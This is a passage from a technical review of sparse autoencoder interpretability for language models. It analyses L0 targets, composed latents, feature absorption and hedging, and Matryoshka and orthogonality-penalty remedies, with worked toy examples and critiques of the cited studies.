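Newer releases use similar L0 values. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with L0 targets of 10, 50, 100 and 150. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* labels values from 60 to 150 "large". The 2026 Qwen-Scope collection, from the Chinese model developer Qwen, includes a dictionary with a labelled L0 of 100 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Researchers who train their own SAEs also choose values in this range. For example, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used $k = 64$ with 131,072 latents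 on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The claim has some support from Google, where McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on how well automated descriptions predicted when latents fired. Better reconstruction is expected at a higher L0, but the small effect on the descriptions' accuracy removes one reason for keeping L0 low. It doesn't show that the latents at higher L0 are closer to the model's features, since a description of a latent's main concept could score well even if the latent contained small pieces of other concepts.

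The estimate of about 200 comes from a few layers of two small models at one width, so it is a weak basis for a specific number in other models, layers or widths. "True L0" may also not be well defined in a language model. Synthetic features are either on or off, but if real ones fade gradually towards zero, the number active depends on how weak a feature can be and still count. A reader of the earlier post raised a related worry about a nearly endless supply of ever rarer features. The reply was that only a small number should still be active on any one input, which is plausible, but nobody has verified it for language models.

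The claim that L0 is set too low is more secure than the exact number. The toy results imply that wider dictionaries need a higher L0, because they can represent more of the features present. An L0 of 10 is therefore hardest to defend in the widest dictionaries, while an L0 of 150 may be close enough in a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

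## When does sparsity favour one latent for "red triangle" over "red" and "triangle"?

When an SAE can't activate enough latents, it may mix missing features into the latents that do fire. It can also activate fewer latents by giving a common combination of features its own latent. This composed latent may reconstruct its inputs perfectly, so a low reconstruction error doesn't rule it out.

### Three colours and three shapes

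*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with an example from Smith's essay. Every input contains one of three colours and one of three shapes. Suppose the six features have perpendicular unit directions and have strength 1 whenever they are present. An SAE can have one latent for each feature or one for each of the nine combinations. In the second case, the "red triangle" latent has the direction $(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}})/\sqrt{2}$, and a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the input.

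| | Separate latents | Composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

Composing halves the number of active latents and cuts the L1 penalty by 29%, even though colour and shape vary independently.

Composed latents require a wider dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents, or 100 composed ones. But an SAE doesn't have to compose every pair. With three colours and three shapes, adding a seventh latent for "red triangle" means one fewer active latent on a ninth of the inputs, if all combinations are equally common. Widening a dictionary reduces the hedging caused by a shortage of latents, but it also makes room for composed latents.

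A one-layer encoder can detect these combinations. If a latent's pre-activation is the red strength plus the triangle strength minus 1, it is positive for a red triangle and zero for a red square.

### Unequal strengths

In practice, a strong red might accompany a weak triangle. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, the best activation for the composed latent is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves a squared error of

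$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}.$$

Separate latents leave no error if both can fire. If only one latent can fire ($k = 1$), the better of the two leaves an error of $b^2$, where $a$ is the stronger strength and $b$ the weaker. The composed latent leaves an error of $(a-b)^2/2$, which is smaller when $b > (\sqrt{2}-1)\,a \approx 0.41a$. If the two strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.083 for the composed latent and 0.167 for the better separate latent.

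The threshold depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. In the table, the stronger feature has strength 1, and the penalties are the ones from the earlier examples, both of which zero out features weaker than 0.1.

| Training rule | The composed latent has the lower loss when the weaker strength exceeds |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.59 |
| Count penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.86 |
| One active latent per input | 0.41 |

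So replacing the L1 penalty with a count penalty reduces the benefit of composing latents in this example. At equal strengths, a composed latent lowers the L1 loss by 0.107 but the count loss by only 0.01.

TopK doesn't penalize activation size, so it removes the L1 incentive to combine features into one latent. But using fewer latents still helps whenever an input contains more features than $k$ allows. Suppose $k = 2$ and an input contains red at strength 1, triangle at 0.8 and an unrelated feature at 0.5. With separate latents for red and triangle, the SAE has to drop the unrelated feature, for a squared error of 0.25. A "red triangle" latent frees a slot for the unrelated feature and reduces the squared error to 0.02. BatchTopK can also use the freed slot on a different input.

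If $k$ is large enough for every feature present, this reason to compose disappears, and the composed latent is worse whenever the strengths differ. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most public SAEs have too low an L0, the low L0 favours composing as well as hedging in those SAEs.

### Rare features and feature splitting

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that composition can also hide features. In Till's example, the model has two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, and the SAE has three latents. Two latents might each learn a common feature when it occurs alone, and the third might learn the pair, which leaves no latent for the rare feature.

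If the features are perpendicular with strength 1 and the L1 penalty has $\lambda = 0.2$, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.107 on each input that contains both common features. A latent for the rare feature lowers it by 0.81 on each input that contains that feature. The latent for the pair therefore reduces the total loss more when the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature. Doubling the L1 penalty lowers this threshold to about 3.3. Under the count penalty of 0.01, the threshold is 99.

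Adding more latents may not prevent composed latents. Till suggested that the SAE might use the extra latents to represent the same pair in different proportions. Three latents at 15, 45 and 75 degrees between two features can reconstruct any mixture of them with one active latent, leaving at most 7% of the mixture's squared length as error. Three colours and three shapes would require 27 latents, three for each of the nine pairs.

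Till used this argument to explain feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wide SAE replace a broad latent from a narrower one. In a 512-latent SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. In a 16,384-latent SAE, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs might be approaching even finer features in the model. Till thought the model might instead have features for "the", for mathematics and for each topic, and that the wider SAE might combine more of them in each latent.

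This would explain why the decoder directions of related latents cluster together. If two latents each combine three perpendicular features and share two of them, their cosine similarity is 2/3. But related directions would also cluster if the model itself represented fine-grained concepts along overlapping directions, so clustering alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is roughly the sum of a "the" direction and a mathematics direction.

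### A toy experiment and its critics

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on toy data with two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each input contained one feature from each set. A tiny network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, storing $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions on one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ likewise on the other. There are four features and four combinations, so a sparse autoencoder needs the same number of latents to represent either.

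The L1 SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the combinations. In the main example with equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the two strengths varied independently, nearly all the SAEs learned composed pairs, across a range of learning rates and penalties.

Commenters raised two objections. The first was that the SAE receives only the activations, which don't determine the basis that generated them, so a network with four features along the diagonals could have produced the same data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes a related general point, that recovering features requires a principle for choosing among many codes that fit equally well. The second objection was that the principal axes of the data lay at 45 degrees to the intended features. With equal strengths $A$, the L1 penalty for reconstructing an input is $2A$ along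 the original axes and $\sqrt{2}A$ along a diagonal.

Anders conceded that the actual features in the equal-strength data were the diagonals, so the SAEs weren't really composing anything. Anders also accepted the explanation for the data with independent strengths, and concluded that two sets of mutually exclusive features were probably not the best way to study the problem.

That second concession may go too far. If the strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square. Their variance is the same in every direction, so strictly speaking there are no principal axes. The original basis is also identifiable in principle, because the two coordinates are independent along the original axes but not along the diagonals, where a point far out on one diagonal must be close to zero on the other. Yet the average L1 penalty for exact reconstruction is 1 along the original axes and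 0.94 along the diagonals. The objective therefore favours composed latents over identifiable features here, although only by 6%.

In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs found the original features, but many still didn't, and changing the learning rate or penalty strength had no consistent effect. Anders and colleagues took this as evidence that composition persists even when the features appear separately. But the same calculation gives an average L1 penalty of 0.63 for the original axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the correct dictionary has the lower loss. The SAEs that learned composed pairs here had probably failed to reach the minimum of their loss, so they are poor evidence that the objective itself causes the distortion. Till had noticed the same failure in many runs on the first dataset, and Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to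 get stuck less often.

### Do SAEs for language models compose features?

The most direct evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which credits Wattenberg and Viégas's *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), among other work, with predicting that sparsity would produce composed latents even for independent features. It found latents in wider GPT-2 SAEs that each resembled several latents from narrower SAEs. Swapping in groups of latents from a wider SAE also lowered both the number of active latents and the reconstruction error on average.

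A meta-SAE, which is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, split a latent about Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

As the width of these SAEs increased from 768 to 49,152 latents, the average number of active latents (L0) rose only from 35 to 42. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that composition in wide dictionaries comes from allowing too few active latents, and that separate features should return if both width and L0 increase.

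Their case rests partly on a theorem, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features and that the data contain every combination of $K$ features with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly can use fewer than $K$ latents per input, and any such dictionary with fewer latents than there are features must sometimes use at least $2K$. Their informal example is the word "sidewalktree", which is efficient for describing a sidewalk and a tree together but not for describing a tree without a sidewalk.

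The theorem doesn't cover the colour-shape example, because the example's strengths are all equal and no input is both red and blue. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries in which no small group of directions is nearly redundant. This excludes a dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", because the "red triangle" direction is a sum of the other two. SAE training has no such restriction, so the theorem doesn't rule out the mixture that Till described.

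Peng and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. In one of the models, they followed latents for words beginning with "a". In the 512-latent SAE, a single latent fired on 96% of the "ab" words. In the 2,048-latent SAE, its closest equivalent fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent contained part of the "a" direction. In the 131,072-latent SAE, a general "a" latent fired on 95% of the "ab" words, alongside a specific "ab" latent.

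Peng and colleagues had raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the narrower SAEs the higher value too, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. This supports the view that the limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. But every "ab" word also begins with "a", so the example is closer to absorption than to a combination of independent features. They also used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features when they decomposed the smaller SAEs, so their method can't reveal composition in the largest SAE.

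Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for composition by measuring how latents respond to phrases. If "yellow" and "shovel" have separate latents, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate new latents and leave the "shovel" latents on. The researchers put 200 nouns into a fixed sentence and added up to five adjectives to each. Typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and more switched off as adjectives were added.

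Composition predicts this, but the measure counts only the latents that switch off, not any "yellow shovel" latent that may replace them. The language model also processes the noun differently after an adjective, so its own features may have changed. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at earlier layers. On the noun itself, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had pre-activations near zero, so small changes could have switched many of them off. Bolik and colleagues leave open whether the instability comes from the SAEs or the model.

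They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 70 known features. When the SAEs were wide enough, the latents for a pair of features were close to the union of the latents for each feature alone, so sparsity doesn't always produce composed latents. Seventy features form 2,415 pairs, and if no pair is especially common, adding a latent for any one of them does little to increase average sparsity.

### Training against decomposable latents

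*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) used the meta-SAE during training. Training penalises the main SAE when the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts, and it alternates between updating the two. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, the best setting reduced the average co-occurrence between latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. Reconstruction error increased by 9.3%.

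Lower co-occurrence is weak evidence of less composition. Levinson measured co-occurrence with the average absolute phi coefficient, a correlation between whether two latents fire. In the colour-shape example with equally common combinations, this average is 0.2 for the six separate latents and 0.125 for the nine composed ones. The composed dictionary scores better because each of its latents fires less often, which makes the negative correlations between mutually exclusive latents weaker.

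In the results table, the effect doesn't grow steadily with the penalty, although Levinson writes that it does. At the strongest penalty, co-occurrence was 2.6% to 3.8% higher than with no penalty, and reconstruction error was 13% to 20% higher.

Some of the case studies involve words with two meanings rather than composed features. One latent fired on "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also", and joint training produced a latent for each sense. It also separated cookies to eat from cookies in a browser. The original latents fired on either meaning, whereas a composed latent requires both of its features to be present, so splitting them is useful but doesn't show that the method would split "red triangle" into its parts. The new latent for "too" meaning "excessively" even seems to be specific to contexts of regret or disappointment, which makes it more like a composed latent than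 the original was.

### Penalties on overlapping directions

Till had proposed a simpler remedy, a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. In the colour-shape example, the separate latents are all perpendicular, while each composed latent has a cosine of 0.5 with the four others that share its colour or shape. A commenter tried such a penalty on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0.

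Penalising similarity between latents' directions didn't help in the two-dimensional toy model. Anders and colleagues found that the SAEs either learned the same composed pairs or let some latents collapse onto the same direction. The four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four original directions, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries. The collapse happened because moving a duplicate latent to an unused direction would first have increased its total similarity to the others. Even in larger models, the penalty has no effect on composed latents that share no parts, because they are already perpendicular. This would be the case if the common combinations were red triangles, green squares and blue circles.

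Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made the idea practical for large dictionaries in *OrtSAE* (2025). At each step, their method randomly divides the latents into groups and penalises each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent in its group, which avoids comparing every pair. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, they report 15% less composition and 65% less absorption than in BatchTopK SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction.

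*OrtSAE* measures composition by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions and calculating how much of their variance it explains. At a later layer, this fell from 0.49 to 0.34 with the penalty. But the penalty acts on those same directions, and pushing them apart makes them harder to compress whether or not they match the model's features. A dictionary of random directions would also score well. Two 2026 papers, *C²R* and *Tree SAE*, use an even more direct score, the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, and treat high similarity as a sign of composition. *C²R* reports a marginally better result than *OrtSAE*.

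Tests that don't depend on the decoder's geometry show less improvement. Korznikov and colleagues found a 6% improvement at removing spurious correlations from a classifier, but little difference in sparse probing or automated interpretability. They found no gain on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, leaves its other attributes unchanged. RAVEL is probably the closest of these tests to separating "red" from "triangle", so the lack of improvement there matters more than the lower composition score.

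A strong penalty can also separate directions that ought to overlap, as those for "cat" and "dog" might. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between all pairs of decoder directions, while *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) restricts its penalty to the top-level latents and compares each one's encoder with the others' decoders. The matching pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) discourages overlap between levels of a hierarchy but allows it within a level. Allowing overlap within a level seems to suit related concepts better, but this design requires the levels to correspond to something in the model.

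### When the model uses the conjunction

A model may need a unit for "red triangle", although all these remedies assume that such a conjunction is a mistake. If the model represented a scene only by adding up feature directions, a red triangle beside a blue square would produce the same sum as a blue triangle beside a red square. To record which colour belongs to which shape, the model could use a dedicated direction for each combination or store the two objects at different token positions.

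Bricken and colleagues made a similar case for "the" in physics, but Einstein is an even clearer example. A language model stores facts about Einstein that don't apply to Max Planck, another famous German physicist, so it can't represent Einstein only as a famous German scientist. The meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in decoder directions unexplained, and some of that may be specific to individual concepts. Levinson, whose method penalises composed latents, grants that the concept of Einstein may warrant a latent of its own.

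Even when the model has a separate direction for "red triangle", the SAE may get that direction wrong. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", and all three are active at strength 1 whenever a red triangle appears. The correct dictionary activates three latents. A single latent pointing along the sum of the three directions reconstructs the input just as well, so sparsity favours it. That latent would correspond to a real unit in the model, but its cosine with the "red triangle" direction would be only 0.58.

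## Do Matryoshka dictionaries cure over-specific latents or trade them for mixed ones?

A "red triangle" latent takes up extra width. But when one feature (the child) implies another (the parent), an SAE can activate fewer latents without getting wider. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that absorption does this by including the parent's direction in the child's latent, so that the parent's latent can stay off. Matryoshka training is a direct attempt to prevent absorption.

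### How the parent's latent falls silent

Suppose a parent feature A and its child B have perpendicular unit directions and strength 1. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents activate when both features are present. The absorbed dictionary also has two latents, but only one activates at a time.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on A alone | Activation on A and B |
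|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $v_A - v_B$ | $v_A$ | 1 | 0 |
| Child | $v_B$ | $v_A + v_B$ | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. When both features are present, absorption reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41, once we scale the child latent's decoder direction to unit length and its activation up to match. Absorption keeps the reconstruction perfect only because B never appears without A. If it did, the child latent would wrongly add A to the reconstruction.

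The paper proves that an SAE can reach this solution gradually. Let the parent's encoder be $v_A - \delta v_B$ and the child's decoder be $v_B + \delta v_A$. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm on inputs with both features is $2 - \delta$. The proof doesn't hold the decoder at unit length, so it overstates how much the penalty falls. The conclusion still holds if the penalty accounts for decoder length, because the penalty is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases.

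Absorption can also be partial. In one toy experiment, the parent's strength varied while the child's stayed at 1. The child's latent supplied a fixed amount of the parent, and the parent's latent supplied the rest, firing at 0.22 when the parent had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both, compared with 1 on the parent alone.

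Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Their data had 12 features, and the SAE could activate an average of two latents per input. The feature frequencies imply a true L0 of 2.14, slightly above that budget. With absorption, the SAE needs only 1.9 latents per input on average, which is within the budget. If the budget were 2.14 or more, dictionaries with and without absorption would both have zero error, and the loss would not favor absorption. The experiment therefore shows that TopK designs absorb when L0 is too low, but not that they must when it is high enough.

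### "Short" and the letter S

To test for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature they could label reliably, and chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the letter from the activations at that word. Then they looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the model, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

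One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But it did not fire on the word "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

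Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model reads the letter of "short" from the same general direction it uses for other words, and that the gap is in the SAE's latent rather than in the model.

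The researchers then calculated an absorption rate, which is the share of the words the probe classified correctly that were absorbed. A word counted as absorbed if all the latents for that letter stayed off and another latent aligned with the probe had a much larger effect on the answer than any other.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and the L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the study on smaller models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The metric probably understates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

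As L0 rose, the letter latents missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These values are well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later estimate of about 200, perhaps because F1 penalises false alarms more than sparse probing does. A narrower SAE would absorb less but hedge more.

### Why nested losses oppose absorption

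A Matryoshka SAE raises the loss when the parent's latent doesn't fire on an input that contains the parent feature. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent's latent, the full dictionary also contains the child's, and each level adds a penalty of 0.01 per active latent. When both features are present, absorption lowers the penalty by 0.01 at each level. But the inner level can't use the child's latent, so its squared error rises from 1 to 2, which far outweighs the total penalty reduction of 0.02.

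An L1 penalty leaves partial absorption. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and equal weights on the two levels, the loss when the child is present is lowest if the parent's latent activates at about 0.82. Shrinkage alone would give 0.9.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where each feature could appear only if its parent did. A standard L1 SAE with a latent for every feature learned parent latents that were silent when a child feature was present, and its child latents pointed partly along their parents' directions. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only small errors. But they adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's penalty during training to match the true L0 and report no such adjustment for the standard SAE. The nested losses may therefore not explain the whole difference.

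The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

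### Results on Gemma-2-2b

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents in five nested levels, the smallest with 2,048, and used BatchTopK activations. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE split each letter across three.

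The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. Some loss is unavoidable if absorption frees up active latents that an SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. At higher L0, though, the two designs damaged the model's predictions about equally. The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train.

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better at isolating concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier can still identify professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class affects only that class's classifier. Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternative designs on both tests. In sparse probing, they beat ordinary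 BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and had the best scores of any design at low L0.

These advantages mostly persisted or grew as the dictionary widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. But on models trained to play chess and Othello, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the state of the board no better than other designs did, and slightly worse at high L0.

Google has since adopted the approach. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with a Matryoshka loss.

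### The inner levels hedge

Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs.

The researchers showed the trade-off with four perpendicular features. The parent appears on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children appears on 15% of those. The SAE has four latents, one of which alone forms the inner level. They multiplied the inner loss by a weight $\beta$ and started every run from the correct dictionary, so any change came from training.

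How much hedging should we expect? Let $q$ be the share of the parent's inputs that also contain a given child, and suppose the parent's latent always fires at strength 1. If its decoder contains an amount $h$ of the child, the part of the squared error that depends on $h$ is

$$\beta\,(h - q)^2 + (1 - q)\,h^2$$

per input with the parent. The first term comes from the inner level, which does best with the child's average, $q$, as in a narrow SAE. The second comes from the full dictionary. When the child is present, its own latent can supply whatever is missing. When the child is absent, no latent can subtract the surplus. The minimum is at

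$$h = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}.$$

| Weight $\beta$ on the inner loss | Calculated amount of each child in the parent's decoder | What the trained SAE learned |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the parent's latent learns only from the inner loss) | 0.15 | Hedging, with some of every child in the parent's latent |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | A nearly correct dictionary |
| 0 (an ordinary SAE) | 0 | Absorption, with a negative amount of every child in the parent's encoder |

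Chanin and colleagues explain the good result at a weight of 0.25 as a cancellation. Hedging adds some of each child to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged, so it can't cancel hedging there. But the formula suggests that the decoder contains little of the children at this weight anyway, whereas at the standard weight of 1 it would contain 0.08 of each.

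An earlier experiment by Bussmann and colleagues fits this account. They blocked the gradients from larger levels to smaller ones, which is equivalent to an infinite weight. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing and SCR got worse, as expected if the inner latents hedged more.

### Choosing the weights in a language model

Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with different loss weights on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Each SAE had five levels, with 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and an L0 of 40. The outermost loss had a weight of 1, and each step inward multiplied the weight by a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and a multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier.

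A multiplier of about 0.75, which reduces the innermost level's weight to 0.32, gave better results than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents per first letter. Absorption was still low at this setting. The sparse-probing tests included parts of speech, which are general enough that they should sit in the innermost levels.

SCR scores, in contrast, were better at higher multipliers. The researchers had expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing, and they don't fully understand why the two differ. SCR also got worse when Bussmann and colleagues reduced the inner weights by weighting each level by the number of latents it added, which for their five levels amounts to a multiplier of about 0.5. Absorption got worse too, but the damage to the model's predictions decreased.

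The sweep supports 0.75 as a practical default, but it is only indirect evidence about hedging because none of these scores measures how much of a child an inner latent contains. Changing the weights also affects absorption and reconstruction, and a change in either could improve a score.

### Why one weight can't suit every feature

No single weight can be right for all children, because $h$ depends on $q$. A frequent child has a large $q$, so the parent's latent picks up more of it, but in the simple two-feature case absorption does not depend on the child's frequency. Silencing the parent's latent reduces activations and raises the inner error only on inputs that contain the child, so a rarer child shrinks both effects by the same factor.

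Chanin and colleagues tested this with the three children occurring 2%, 20% and 50% of the time when the parent was present. They found the best compromise at a weight of about 0.17. At that weight, the formula puts 0.003, 0.04 and 0.13 of the respective children in the parent's decoder. As expected, the trained parent latent hedged slightly towards the most frequent child and showed slight absorption by the rarest.

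The amount of mixing also depends on which levels the latents are in. Suppose a parent's latent is in the innermost of five equally weighted levels and its child appears with it 15% of the time. If the child's latent is in the second level, only one of the five losses is computed without it, and the parent's decoder contains 0.03 of the child. If the child's latent is in the outermost level, four losses are computed without it, and the amount is 0.12, close to the 0.15 of a narrow SAE. A multiplier of 0.75 reduces these amounts to 0.02 and 0.11, so it helps little when the child's latent is in the outermost level.

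The paper suggests learning a separate weight for each latent. That could help with unequal frequencies, but a parent can have both common and rare children, as in its example. A complete solution would need a weight for each parent-child pair.

### A threshold for losing the children

*HiPACE* (September 2026) derives the penalty at which a family of related features collapses into one latent. In its model, the parent latent survives and the child latents disappear. The paper calls this "absorption" too, but absorption in the first-letter tests is almost the reverse, because the child latents survive and the parent latent develops gaps.

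The model gives each child a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is what distinguishes that child, and all these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. If $k$ children are present, one latent for each costs $\lambda k$ under a count penalty and leaves no error. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

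$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. With one child there is no threshold, and the child's latent always wins. This case resembles the first-letter task, because a token such as "short" is only one word. The winning latent also contains $v$, so it has absorbed the parent in Chanin and colleagues' sense, which makes the formula compatible with their results.

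Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to $\alpha^2$ if it fixes the first latent along $v$. The parent's latent then fires anyway, and adding the detail of one child increases the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$ and reduces the error by $\alpha^2$. Suppose two children are present, $\alpha^2$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. An ordinary SAE could use two child latents, for a total loss of 0.8. Because the parent has its own latent, a Matryoshka SAE would have a loss of 1.2 if it represented both details and 0.9 if it used the parent's latent alone, so it would drop the details.

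This result depends on the first latent pointing exactly along $v$, which *HiPACE* acknowledges requires an additional assumption about the data or the training. In the paper's data model, the best direction for a single latent is the average of all $K$ children in the family, which is at an angle of $\arctan(\alpha/\sqrt{K})$ to $v$. For eight children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, that is 10 degrees. The derivation therefore excludes by assumption the hedging that the inner level would produce.

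The experiments provide limited support. The predicted thresholds were within 15% of the simulated ones in all 30 settings, but the simulations compared the loss of the same two strategies, so they mainly check the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on the synthetic data switched strategies within one active latent of the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings.

A preregistered test on Pythia-160m, across 50 families of words, failed. The researchers had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and how consistently a single latent dominated a family, but they found +0.41. They traced the problem to family size and developed a different measure based on decoder directions. On new families, this measure correlated negatively with the threshold, as predicted, at −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. The tests used ordinary TopK SAEs, so they are not evidence that Matryoshka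 SAEs have a lower threshold.

### Red and triangle have no parent

The strongest results for Matryoshka SAEs, on the toy tree and the first-letter task, involve parent and child features, where the child implies the parent. Neither colour nor shape implies the other, so it is unclear which should come first in the dictionary.

Nested losses can still discourage composed latents if the levels happen to be the right size. With three colours and three shapes, an inner level of six latents can reconstruct everything with one latent per feature, but it is too small to hold all nine combinations. If the outer level then added a "red triangle" latent that replaced the two separate ones, the inner squared error on red triangles would rise from 0 to 2, far more than the reduction in a count penalty of 0.01 per active latent. But if the smallest level has room for nine latents, the combinations can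 also reconstruct everything, with half as many active latents, so the nested losses do nothing to favour separate features.

In practice, the inner level has too few latents to represent every concept. A part is usually more common than any combination that contains it, so the inner level should tend to learn parts. It is hard to predict how often this happens in a language model, because researchers choose the level sizes without knowing how many features there are.

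Bussmann and colleagues report two signs of less composition in Matryoshka SAEs. Decoder directions were less similar to their nearest neighbours, and a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka dictionary in this test, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. But reducing absorption alone would improve both scores. If two children have absorbed the same parent, their latents have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with the parent's latent. Without absorption, all these cosines would be zero, even if every "red triangle" latent remained in the dictionary.

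The SCR results are more relevant because profession and gender are separate factors. A "female nurse" latent would make it hard to remove gender without also removing profession. But a general "female" latent that fires wherever it should would also improve the score, so the gain could come from less absorption.

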